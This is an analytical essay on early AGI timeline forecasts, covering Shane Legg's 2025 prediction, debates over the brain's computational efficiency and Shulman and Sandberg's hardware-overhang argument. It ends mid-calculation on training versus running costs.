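Research on the brain's reward system was going well. Legg thought the system used a kind of temporal difference learning, a method in which the learner predicts future reward and updates the prediction as events unfold. Suppose a chess player rates their chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% after the next few moves. The first estimate was probably too low, so the player raises it by a fraction of the 20-point difference, without waiting for the game to end. Legg recommended Dayan's papers on how this method relates to dopamine in the brain. Researchers had evidence for three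 versions of the method and hadn't settled which one the brain uses. Still, when Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea how it worked.

The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was much harder to understand. Neuroscientists would soon have detailed maps of its wiring, but Legg didn't think the maps alone would explain much, and researchers could observe the cortex at work only in limited ways. He expected their research on the cortex to be of little use to AGI for at least five years.

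He looked to machine learning instead. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and several related methods would become powerful enough to do the cortex's job inside an AGI. A deep belief network is a neural network with several layers, each of which learns to model patterns in the output of the one below. Given photographs, the first layer might detect edges and a later one whole shapes. This helps a reinforcement learner such as a robot, which almost never sees exactly the same camera image twice and would learn almost nothing if it had to learn the value of each image separately. If a network first reduces the image to "a cup, on the left, within reach", the robot can use what it learned from other cups.

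Another commenter had read a fair number of neuroscience papers without finding anything distinctly relevant to AGI, or any sign of when things would become clearer. Legg replied that people had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but the brain's use of it showed that it could be an important part of a working design. He thought each such hint rules out a large share of the designs researchers would otherwise have to consider.

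This is a good reason to work on reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because researchers need every necessary part first. The experts Legg consulted were talking about the part they understood best, and he had only his own guess about the cortex.

His guess about the direction of research was good. DeepMind counts DQN among its biggest breakthroughs. The system mastered Atari video games in 2013 by combining a deep neural network with reinforcement learning. But simpler ways of training networks with many layers soon replaced deep belief networks.

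Five weeks before the post, in a London talk on Halloween, Legg described what might follow if both parts came together. According to the summary in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009), he supposed that by the early 2020s ordinary desktops would run at a petaflop and many groups would be working on brain-like designs. The most promising groups would get time on exaflop supercomputers, a thousand times faster than the machines they had developed their programs on. Wood feared that this one step might make an almost human-level program superintelligent. Legg also expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe. So even with algorithms as the main obstacle, the supply of hardware could determine how suddenly things changed once someone overcame it.

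### Where 2025 came from

Legg wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He added that when it happened, sceptics would deny it. He didn't define human level AGI, which makes the forecast harder to check. More recently he has given a 50% chance by 2028 of what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI, which would cover the most exceptional human achievements, three to six years after that.

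Legg settled on the date before he drew on neuroscience. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said he formed the view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that improve with more of both would therefore become steadily more valuable, giving people more reason to look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing and data more valuable, attracting more investment in both. Legg worked out that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected big things to start happening then.

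Legg gave this account two decades later, when large language models had made it look prescient, and he didn't mention the growth of data in the 2009 post. If he remembered correctly, though, his date first came from a version of the hardware argument with data added. He then spent years learning about AI and the brain, concluded that algorithms were now the main question, and kept the same most likely year. He probably used what he had learned to explain how the algorithms could be developed by then, though the new evidence may have happened to support the old date exactly.

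### Fitting the distribution

In 2009 Legg tried to make his AGI forecast more precise. His mode, the single most likely year, was still 2025. His mean was 2028, because he gave a fair amount of probability to the years from 2030 to 2040. He put a 90% chance on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036.

He named the shape of the distribution two years later. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, as a log-normal with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The Uncertain Future used the same kind of curve, counting from 1950, but Legg didn't give a starting year. Counting from the beginning of 2010, just after the first post, puts the mode 15 years away and the mean 18. If the bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

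mode: e^(μ − σ²) = 15

mean: e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second by the first removes μ:

e^(3σ²/2) = 18/15 = 1.2, so σ² ≈ 0.122 and σ ≈ 0.349

The median of a log-normal is e^μ, which is the mode multiplied by e^(σ²):

15 × e^0.122 ≈ 16.9 years

This gives a median of about 2027. The middle 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the 90% interval runs from 16.9 × e^(−1.645 × 0.349) to 16.9 × e^(1.645 × 0.349), or 9.5 to 30.1 years. That is mid-2019 to early 2040, a span of over 20 years, compared with the 18 Legg stated.

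The starting year hardly affects the median, which is still 2027 when counting from 2000, when he began giving the date, or from 2012, just after he named the distribution. The interval changes to 25 years with the early start and 19 with the late one, both wider than the interval he stated.

The table compares the fitted curve with Legg's own figures, rounded to the nearest year. It assumes that his 90% interval left 5% on each side. The last row comes from a 2011 interview on Less Wrong, in which he gave the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI if no global catastrophe prevented it.

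| | 5% by | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | 95% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's post, December 2009 | 2018 | not given | not given | not given | 2036 |
| Log-normal from 2010, mode 2025, mean 2028 | 2020 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Legg's interview, 2011 | not given | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | not given |

The three rows have similar central dates but give different probabilities for late dates. In 2009 Legg left about 5% for the years after 2036, while the fitted curve leaves 11%. His interview answers fit a different log-normal almost perfectly, one that starts in 2011 with a median of 2028 and σ of about 0.65. It has a mode of 2022 and a mean of 2032, and it leaves 28% for the years after 2036. That is more than five times as much as in 2009, though he said at the end of the year that he hadn't changed his forecast. His estimate of the central date was evidently more stable than his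 estimate of how wrong it might be.

### Shulman's objection

In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman questioned the width of Legg's range. He asked whether most people as clever as Legg, with as much knowledge of AI and neuroscience, would give similarly clustered predictions, and apparently they would not. Shulman thought that anyone 90% confident in 2018 to 2036 therefore needed a good explanation of why the others had reached different conclusions.

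Legg replied that he didn't know many people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that selection bias was quite likely, both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all three subjects.

Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, as someone who disagreed "very strongly" with the estimates, especially the 90% one. Shulman didn't report what dates Tenenbaum preferred. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," but he thought Tenenbaum approached the problem from cognitive science, which was unlikely to help much with AGI. When Shulman asked how much of it he had read, Legg said not a lot, but that the example papers people had sent him seemed speculative and closer to philosophy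 than to science. He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

The objection could require a large change to Legg's forecast. Suppose an equally well-informed colleague gives the years 2018 to 2036 only a 30% chance, compared with Legg's 90%. If Legg trusts the colleague's judgement as much as his own, he should average the two and say 60%. To say even 85%, he would have to give his own judgement eleven times as much weight. People sometimes have good reason to do that, such as evidence the other person hasn't seen. Legg's reason was that cognitive science hadn't impressed him, based on a few papers.

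The disagreement also went well beyond cognitive science. Even the researchers at AGI-09, a very sympathetic audience, had spread their dates far more widely than Legg did. He might have answered that the visible AGI researchers were an unusual sample, because most kept quiet about their interest for fear of being labelled cranks. But he also told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose papers on deep belief networks he recommended to readers of the post, had both thought he was "pretty crazy" to make the prediction. If the leading experts on the method he was counting on rejected his date, he couldn't explain the disagreement by saying that his critics worked in the wrong field.

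Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023 and began to expect human-level AI within five to 20 years. This supports Legg's central date, but it doesn't show that 90% confidence was justified in 2009, when he had no good explanation for why they disagreed with him.

### An exaflop by 2020

The writer gwern logged Legg's prediction of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 on PredictionBook, a website for tracking forecasts. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is well suited to checking the prediction because it uses a version of LINPACK, the benchmark in Legg's graph.

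Legg's forecast was slightly wrong. TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) put Fugaku, a Japanese machine, at 442 petaflops in the last list of 2020, a little under half an exaflop. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine on the list to pass 10¹⁸, scoring 1.102 exaflops in TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), published that June. Legg was off by a factor of a little over two, or about eighteen months, which is close for a forecast made eleven years ahead and qualified with "about".

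The miss could be smaller if unranked machines or other benchmarks count. China has several exascale-class machines that it hasn't entered in the ranking, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), and one of them may have been running before Frontier. Fugaku also reached 2 exaflops in 2020 on a separate benchmark that allows the less precise arithmetic neural networks often use. But Legg's graph showed ordinary LINPACK scores, and he missed by that standard.

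His forecast of 10²⁰ before 2030 is much further from being met. LineShine, a Chinese machine, led TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list with 2.198 exaflops, so the top score had only doubled in the four years since Frontier. LineShine still led in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Reaching 10²⁰ in time would take a 45-fold increase in about three years.

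But the ranking has become a poor guide to the largest collections of computing power, because so much of the new hardware goes to AI companies. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that the two largest AI data centres have the equivalent of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips between them. Each H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the two sites together could do about 2 × 10²¹ at full speed. Legg will therefore probably be wrong about 10²⁰ on the benchmark he used, although AI companies have already passed that number in the low-precision arithmetic they need.

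### A proto-AGI by the end of 2019

In his December 2011 post, Legg added a prediction with an earlier deadline. He expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language. It would have learned essentially all of these abilities rather than having them programmed in, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

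When the eight years were up, a Less Wrong member asked how close researchers had come. Another replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to build a single system with all of those abilities, although rudimentary learned versions of each existed separately. Legg had described one system, so his prediction as written failed.

Forum members judged the forecast more generously after DeepMind published Gato in 2022. Gato is a single neural network that can play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. One member thought it seemed to qualify and that Legg had come surprisingly close. The member also guessed that someone who had really tried could have built such a system in 2019. If so, the technology allowed roughly what Legg had forecast, but nobody tried hard enough to build it by then. Legg was unusually able to affect the result,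 since his own company, DeepMind, was among the few with the staff and money to try.

Gato doesn't meet the whole description either. It handles images, text and movement, and it learned its skills from examples, but it can't process sound. It also generally needed further training on examples of an unfamiliar task to do it well, so it probably couldn't solve new problems in the sense Legg meant. Counting it as the proto-AGI means dropping one of his requirements and reading another loosely, and it would still be more than two years late.

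Patel brought up Gato and asked why systems that combine images, games and actions had impressed people less than ChatGPT. Legg said it was "early days" and didn't claim Gato as a success. He expected the next landmark that people would remember to be a much fuller combination of speech, pictures and video.

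## The August 2010 argument over the brain's efficiency

Legg thought the brain looked like a sensible design for a general intelligence. The brain's efficiency matters to the hardware argument because the more computation the brain wastes, the smaller a computer could be and still match it. Forum members argued about this efficiency in August 2010, in the comments on an unrelated post.

The argument took place in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post in which a graduate student in pure mathematics complained that Yudkowsky's claims about his own importance put clever people off thinking about threats to humanity's survival. Three commenters did most of the arguing. Jacob Cannell (jacob_cannell) thought the brain was close to the best possible design, and wedrifid thought it was nowhere near. Tim Tyler (timtyler) doubted that Cannell was asking a sensible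 question.

### What a long wait for AGI could show

Cannell asked how long Moore's law would have to continue without AGI before people accepted that the brain's circuits were well optimised for intelligence. He meant "optimised" in a computer scientist's sense, and wanted to know how far the brain is above the minimum memory and number of steps that a given ability requires.

Tyler called this a curious question. He thought adding hardware might show how hard it is to find a working design for intelligence, but wouldn't reveal much about how good the brain's design is. Cannell answered that more hardware does help, because researchers can search for designs faster and training a mind takes an enormous amount of computing.

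An example with invented numbers suggests that Tyler was mostly right. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two possibilities: the brain is near the minimum, or it uses 10,000 times more computation than it needs. If it is that wasteful, computers become powerful enough for AGI about 20 years before they match the brain, assuming that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Suppose also that once computers are powerful enough, researchers have a 2% chance each year of finding the right program. The chance that they fail for all 20 years is

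0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

If the brain is efficient, failure over the same period is certain. Twenty years without AGI therefore raise the probability of an efficient brain from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.67), or 60%. If researchers had a 10% chance of success each year, the same wait would raise it to 89%. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the search is, which nobody in the thread knew.

Waiting longer doesn't do much to settle whether the brain is efficient either. Once computers match the brain, they could run the brain's own algorithm, so AGI is possible whether the brain is efficient or not. More years without AGI would mostly show that nobody has found even that algorithm. An AGI on a computer much weaker than a brain would be far more informative, because it would prove Cannell wrong.

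### The case for an efficient brain

Cannell mainly argued that evolution had had plenty of time and had produced well-optimised cells, then a good way of computing with electrical and chemical signals, and then good circuits built from those parts. He saw no evidence that much simpler circuits could do what insects do with their small number of neurons. He also wrote that when engineers used evolutionary algorithms, which vary designs and keep the best ones, to design circuits, the results were complex and messy but close to optimal.

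Cannell's most specific example was the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, where many cells respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so describing the scene by its edges takes less information than listing every point. He called this provably optimal compression, but it is optimal only under particular assumptions about what images are like and which details are worth keeping. An efficient code for edges at this early stage of vision is also weak evidence about the circuits people use to plan or do algebra.

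There is better evidence that the brain uses energy efficiently. Laughlin, a neuroscientist, lists several ways it saves energy, including short wiring, small components and codes that avoid repeating information. Electrical signals take 65% of the energy that neurons use in grey matter, and a chemical signal uses about a tenth as much energy as an electrical one. With its energy so limited, the brain probably doesn't send many signals it could easily do without. But a brain could use very little energy per signal and still run a poor algorithm.

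Cannell wanted his opponents to consider vision, because the least computation needed to see as well as a person is a definite quantity. Machine vision in 2010 was far behind human vision. Until someone built a better system than the human one or proved a limit, he wrote, there was no reason to believe that human vision was orders of magnitude less efficient than the best possible. This is true, but it gives no reason to believe that human vision is close to that limit either. Within about five years, neural networks rivalled people at sorting photographs into categories, though this is a small part of what human vision does.

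### Wedrifid's replies

Wedrifid called the brain a "ridiculously inefficient contraption". Evolution had to make it from parts that DNA can produce, for the environments that animals happened to live in. He thought it would be shocking if the result were also near the optimum for general intelligence.

He answered the question about Moore's law with "A Sperm Whale and a bowl of Petunias", two things that an improbability machine creates in mid-air in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He explained that Moore's law could continue forever without producing AGI, because computing power doesn't turn into a mind just by growing. Without better understanding, people could build AGI only with ridiculous amounts of brute force. As an example, he said that even Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, could produce an AGI given a large enough random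 grid and enough time.

He also suggested measuring the brain's waste by cutting parts out to see whether IQ fell, and named the prefrontal cortex as a candidate. Cannell complained that he was avoiding the questions. The test wouldn't have worked, because some people with prefrontal damage keep normal IQ scores but can no longer manage their lives.

In a related exchange, another commenter defended wedrifid by comparing the brain with Google, arguing that you can believe a much better search engine is possible without being able to build one. Cannell replied that several independent lines of evidence suggested, but did not yet prove, that the brain's learning algorithm was in the optimal complexity class, and that improvements would therefore be small.

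That conclusion doesn't follow, because a complexity class describes how the work grows as a problem gets bigger and ignores any fixed multiple. If the best algorithm takes *n* steps on a problem of size *n* and the brain's takes 10,000*n*, both are in the same class, but the brain does 10,000 times as much work. Cannell could therefore have been right about the brain's complexity class even if wedrifid was right that the brain is wasteful.

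### What most people were supposed to believe

Tyler and Cannell also disagreed about what most people thought. Tyler said that most people thought the problem was software and that supercomputers were already powerful enough. Cannell agreed that the problem was mostly software but considered this a minority view. He thought most people followed Moravec and Kurzweil in believing that AI needed hardware within about a factor of ten of the brain.

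Tyler didn't think Moravec or Kurzweil had ever mainly blamed hardware. He said Moravec had charted computing power because it was easy to measure. Tyler thought AI would need roughly brain-level hardware to compete with human workers on cost, but that anyone content with running a single mind on a supercomputer could do without such hardware.

A fourth commenter asked why a machine three times slower than a person would be competitive when one 10,000 times slower would not. Computers were already much faster than humans at most of the tasks people knew how to program. Tyler said that taking over most jobs would require bigger and cheaper artificial brains, and that further details of his reasoning were "not available at this time". The commenter suspected that Tyler was assuming human-like tasks need human-like hardware, and was underestimating how much better a designed mind could be than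 an evolved one.

Neither Tyler nor Cannell gave any numbers on what people believed, and they may have had different people in mind. About half of the published analyses that Grace later collected extrapolated from hardware, which fits Cannell's impression. Tyler's impression is consistent with the answers of researchers at AGI-09, who barely changed their predicted dates when asked to assume $100 billion in funding.

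### The storage bet

Cannell then narrowed the question to the smallest number of bits that could represent a mind equivalent to a human one. Wedrifid didn't give a number, but offered to bet at even odds that the brain was at least four orders of magnitude above the optimum.

Cannell started from the usual assumption that each synapse, or connection between neurons, stores a few bits. He took his range for the whole brain, 100 terabytes to 1 petabyte, from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Dividing by 10,000 gives 10 to 100 gigabytes. He asked why, if a human mind could fit into so little storage, evolution had not found a way to do it.

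But wedrifid had been counting something else. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and, by his count, about as many supporting cells, and nearly all of them contain the complete human genome. One copy of the genome is about 3 billion letters long, at 2 bits a letter, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes. Two hundred billion copies come to

2 × 10¹¹ × 0.75 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ bytes

which is at least 150,000 times Cannell's figure. Four orders of magnitude below that is 15 petabytes, more than Cannell thought the brain held in the first place. Counted this way, wedrifid wins the bet just by deleting duplicates.

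Another commenter objected to counting every copy of the DNA. The commenter argued that if a central server held the DNA and controlled each cell remotely, the brain would work the same way, and nobody would count the DNA more than once. Wedrifid replied that this would be a different algorithm, and that you could then discard the brain and run the server. Genes also matter while the brain is working, because alcohol or a lack of oxygen can change which ones are active. The two eventually agreed that the brain was probably inefficient, since evolution can't look ahead.

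Counting what people remember gives a much lower figure. Two months earlier, Henson (2010) had answered a question on a transhumanist mailing list about the source of the estimate of "a few bits per second" for human memory by pointing to a 1988 article by Ralph Merkle (*extropy-chat Digest, Vol 81, Issue 37*). At 2 bits a second for 16 hours a day, someone would store about 370 megabytes in 70 years. But this estimate covers only what people can recall, and probably leaves out most of what they need to recognise a face or ride a bicycle.

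Language models now offer something to compare with the bet. The size of a model's file is roughly its number of parameters, the values it learns in training, times the bits used to store each one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, has 117 billion parameters and stores most of them in about 4.25 bits each:

117 × 10⁹ × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 62 × 10⁹ bytes

| What is counted | Approximate size |
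|---|---|
| What one person can recall, at 2 bits per waking second | 0.4 GB |
| One copy of the human genome | 0.75 GB |
| The bet's limit for a human-equivalent mind, by Cannell's count | 10–100 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 671 billion parameters at 8 bits | 671 GB |
| All the brain's synapses, by Cannell's count | 100,000–1,000,000 GB |
| The DNA in every brain cell, as wedrifid counted | 150,000,000,000 GB |

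A file of 62 gigabytes falls inside the range but doesn't win the bet for wedrifid, because the bet was about a mind equivalent to a human one. Gpt-oss-120b has absorbed more facts than any person, but it handles only text and doesn't keep learning as it works. Even if it did match a person, the file would be 16,000 times smaller than Cannell's high estimate for the brain but only 1,600 times smaller than his low one, and the bet required a factor of 10,000.

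Larger models don't win the bet for Cannell either, because it concerns the smallest possible file. DeepSeek-R1 shows only that one company used 671 gigabytes. A human-equivalent model of any size would set an upper limit on the minimum, so a small enough one could eventually prove wedrifid right. To prove him wrong, someone would need a mathematical argument that nothing that small can work.

### A gradual wall around 2020

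Cannell returned to the subject around January 2011, in an exchange about whether Moore's law would last long enough for AGI. He expected chip progress to meet a "slow ramping wall" by about 2020, as transistors became harder to shrink. He thought other improvements would then be enough to reach AGI.

One was cheaper manufacturing. Much of the price of a new processor pays for research into the latest manufacturing process, and Cannell estimated that a transistor on the newest chips cost 100 times more than one made in bulk by a slightly older process. If transistors stopped shrinking, prices would fall towards the bulk rate, and it could become affordable to build an AI from large amounts of repetitive circuitry like the brain's.

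The other was specialised hardware. Cannell thought ordinary processors were about 10,000 times less efficient at AGI algorithms than they could be. He equated this gap with a decade of untapped progress, though at a doubling every eighteen months it would be two decades. A circuit for exact multiplication can use tens of thousands of transistors, which is wasteful if the algorithm only has to add up a vast number of rough estimates.

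Someone asked how Cannell could know this when nobody knew what AGI algorithms looked like. Cannell replied that every serious approach he had seen used most of its computing for large matrix multiplications, with some simple steps in between, so the details hardly mattered. His critic thought it would be a mistake to fix an algorithm in hardware while researchers were still improving it. He also doubted that the brain was a good guide to the ideal chip, since people knew only that it was better than anything else they had seen. Cannell compared this to refusing to call Usain Bolt extremely good at running, though Bolt is only the fastest human and a cheetah can run about twice as fast.

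Growth in transistor counts slowed at about the time he expected. Nvidia's largest chip had 3 billion transistors in 2010 and 54 billion in 2020, so the number doubled about every two and a half years, partly because the chip got bigger. By 2024 the company could fit 104 billion on a single piece of silicon of about the largest size that factories can print, a doubling time of slightly over four years.

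Cannell was also right about specialised hardware. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated in 2023 that the company's chips had become about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks in a decade, and that better manufacturing accounted for a factor of only 2.5. The remaining factor of 400 came mostly from less precise arithmetic and from instructions that carry out large parts of a matrix multiplication at once. Graphics cards were already well ahead of ordinary processors on this kind of work, so Cannell's factor of 10,000 looks reasonable.

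His prediction about cheap manufacturing has proved less accurate. AI companies have kept buying chips made by the newest and most expensive processes, and have gained much of their extra computing power by spending more. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* warned that the computing power going into language models might reach fundamental limits by the end of the 2020s. Cannell later gave a 65% chance that graphics cards and similar chips would perform about ten times more operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundred times more.

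### Cannell's 2022 essay

In 2022 Cannell published a long essay on the brain's efficiency. This time he focused on energy and compared the brain with the physical limits on any computer. If the brain were a million times less efficient than those limits allow, hardware could improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual rate, but an intelligence explosion could speed it up enough to cause a sudden takeoff. Cannell argued that the brain was already near the practical limits, so AI would match it only towards the end of Moore's law, when hardware had little room left to improve.

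Cannell thought the same argument favoured early dates for AGI. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how much it can compute, whatever its design. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and reliable signals need far more energy than the minimum. Cannell concluded that the brain couldn't be doing many more operations per second than a modern graphics card. If so, the brain's own computation is far below the 10²⁵ FLOP/s at the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

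But graphics cards have far less memory than a brain. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 of them linked together. They could run about 1,000 copies of the same mind at human speed, but they couldn't run one copy 1,000 times faster. The system would use about a megawatt, or a kilowatt per copy, and renting it would cost $5,000 to $20,000 a year per copy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that energy efficiency was about as relevant to AGI as cheese efficiency. An AI that consumed a million tonnes of cheese a second would be impractical, he said, but nobody plans AI around cheese. He put energy at less than a tenth of the cost of computing, so developers could buy more of it instead of matching the brain's efficiency. He added that aircraft designers had never needed to match the energy efficiency of birds.

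Cannell and Kokotajlo agreed that using a billion times more energy than the brain would make AGI impossible in practice, and that using a thousand times more would not. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a machine that draws 1,000 times the brain's power costs about $17,500 a year to run, less than most American workers earn. At a billion times, the bill is $17.5 billion. Cannell put graphics cards at roughly 100 times the brain's energy use, well within the affordable range. He thought the main obstacle to early AGI was knowledge, but Kokotajlo thought AGI was more likely to come from running bigger models on massive supercomputers than from great new insights.

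They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards. A commenter called Yonadav took Cannell's model to mean that an intelligence explosion would stall at around a billion human-brain equivalents until the AI could greatly increase the world's energy supply. At a kilowatt each, that many would use more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Yonadav had previously expected such an explosion to go far beyond humanity's combined brainpower. Kokotajlo thought humans would have lost control long before that point. He pointed out that SpaceX's employees eat no more than the same number of schoolchildren but can do far more. He accepted, though, that an energy company would probably notice a project on that scale.

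Another critic accepted that the brain was efficient but questioned whether this mattered for AI. The brain has to stay cool inside a skull and run on the energy the body can supply. Evolution may have found a very good design within those limits, but an engineer with a power station and a cooling plant doesn't face them. To show that AI couldn't far surpass the brain, Cannell would have to show that the brain's constraints also apply to computers.

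## Shulman and Sandberg on software limits and surplus hardware

Cannell's 2022 essay was about how much computers could still improve once AI matched the brain. In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had asked how much computing power people would already own by then. They concluded that the later human-level AI arrived, the more suddenly it would change things.

They presented the argument on 6 October 2010 at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Munich. Sandberg summarised it on his blog the next day, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He began with a version of the hardware argument that he attributed to Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the writer James Martin:

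1. Moore's law will lead to cheap processors as powerful as a brain by, for example, 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, programmers will need at most 30 years to create human-level AI.
3. AI at that level will set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.
4. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion by 2070.

In the abstract of their conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) allow two decades for the software instead of three, which puts human-level AI before 2060.

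Sandberg found the first premise pretty plausible, and he had been amazed by how optimistic the chip industry's latest roadmap was. He thought the third was moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and humans didn't evolve to be good at AI research. Critics such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the philosopher David Chalmers usually attacked the second premise, because someone can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program a mind.

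### What a billion times more hardware had bought

Much of the talk was about whether better hardware had made AI programs perform better. In many fields the link was real but weak. Faster computers had brought impressive gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and they let researchers use larger datasets. They also helped indirectly, because the spread of computing drew more clever people into computer science. But better software often produced bigger jumps than better hardware.

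Sandberg pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. A billionfold increase in forty years is a doubling every 16 months.

The comparison is less damaging to the hardware argument than it sounds. Intelligence has no unit of measurement, so nobody can say what a billionfold improvement in it would look like. AI researchers also hadn't had a billionfold increase in computing power. By Moravec's count, their machines stayed near a million instructions per second until 1990, and the two-card PC that Legg described in 2009 managed about 10¹³ operations per second. That is roughly a ten-millionfold increase, nearly all of it after 1990. Someone who thought hardware was the main obstacle could reasonably have said that researchers had only just begun to test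 what more computing power could do.

Sandberg thought progress was slow because AI depends on steps that have to happen one after another. Important new algorithms are rare, and adding researchers doesn't make them arrive much faster. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. Experiments take time to design and run, and researchers often can't choose the next one until they see the last one's results. If this is the real obstacle, progress should be slow, intermittent and hard to predict.

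### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

As soon as the first human-level AI works, its owners can use extra hardware to run it faster, make it cleverer or run more copies. Sandberg treated all of these as more "effective intelligence", and thought that having more of it would make the intelligence explosion bigger and faster.

Suppose first that researchers know how to build the AI but lack the hardware to run it. They will build it as soon as they can barely afford a powerful enough computer. Sandberg imagined a project on the future equivalent of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer IBM was then building. The first AI would take up nearly the whole machine. Its makers couldn't run a second copy until they found more money or computers got cheaper, so the intelligence explosion would at first proceed only about as fast as Moore's law.

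If software is the obstacle, computers pass the level of the brain and keep improving while researchers look for the right program. By the time they find it, one copy needs only a small part of the hardware they own, and they can run a great many at once. If prices halve every 18 months and the software arrives *d* years after a project could first afford to run it, the price of one copy at the start now buys

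2^(*d*/1.5) copies

| Software delay (years) | Copies for the original price of one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 15 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1,000,000 |

By the same table, growth would be gradual in the other case. A project that could just afford one copy, and whose budget never grew, would take 15 years to reach a thousand. If the software were instead delayed by 15 years, the same project could run a thousand copies on the first day.

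People came to call this surplus a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. The term has since acquired other meanings. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked some friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that there is already enough hardware for human-level AI. The post argues that this concept is useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods.

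Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute made a similar case a few months after the talk. She wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, and that if they were right, there might be enough hardware to run the first AIs far faster than human speed (Salamon 2011).

The size of the surplus depends on when the software delay starts. Sandberg wrote of cheap processors, but the first project to build an AI won't be limited to a cheap one. If "cheap" means $1,000, a project with $1 billion could afford the same computing power 20 price halvings, or 30 years, earlier. If such processors arrived in 2040 and the software was ready, that project could run a million copies immediately. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, an AI that arrives in the same year as cheap brain-equivalent hardware is therefore very late. The gradual case requires someone to have the software while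 only the richest projects can run it.

### Could AI be late and gradual?

Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth, but someone who expects Moore's law to end soon can do so fairly easily. If prices stop falling five years after a project can afford brain-equivalent hardware, the same money buys only enough hardware for ten copies, however many decades the software takes. Shulman told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he expected hardware progress to slow dramatically during the century.

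The trade-off between hardware and software, which Grace later illustrated with Go programs, poses a more serious difficulty. Researchers who can't find an efficient program will try to make up for it with a bigger computer. They might get human-level AI from a crude program that needs a thousand brains' worth of computing, long before anyone discovers one that needs a single brain's worth. The first AI would then use nearly all the hardware its makers could afford, even though software had been the main obstacle. A large surplus builds up only if crude programs fail at every affordable size and a better one suddenly succeeds.

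Sandberg's description of AI as a search for rare insights makes this sort of sudden success plausible. If progress instead comes mostly from many small improvements, as Hanson argued in the 2008 takeoff debate, people will use up the spare hardware along the way on programs that are nearly good enough.

### Training costs far more than running

Shulman and Sandberg considered only the computation needed to run an AI. This is about right for a brain emulation, since running it takes most of the computation once researchers have the scan and the model of the neurons. Modern AI systems, however, are neural networks, which developers have to train before anyone can use them. The training compute, the total number of operations this takes, is enormous compared with what one copy needs afterwards.

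Take a cluster of computers that performs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and uses them to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If each copy produces 10 tokens a second, then

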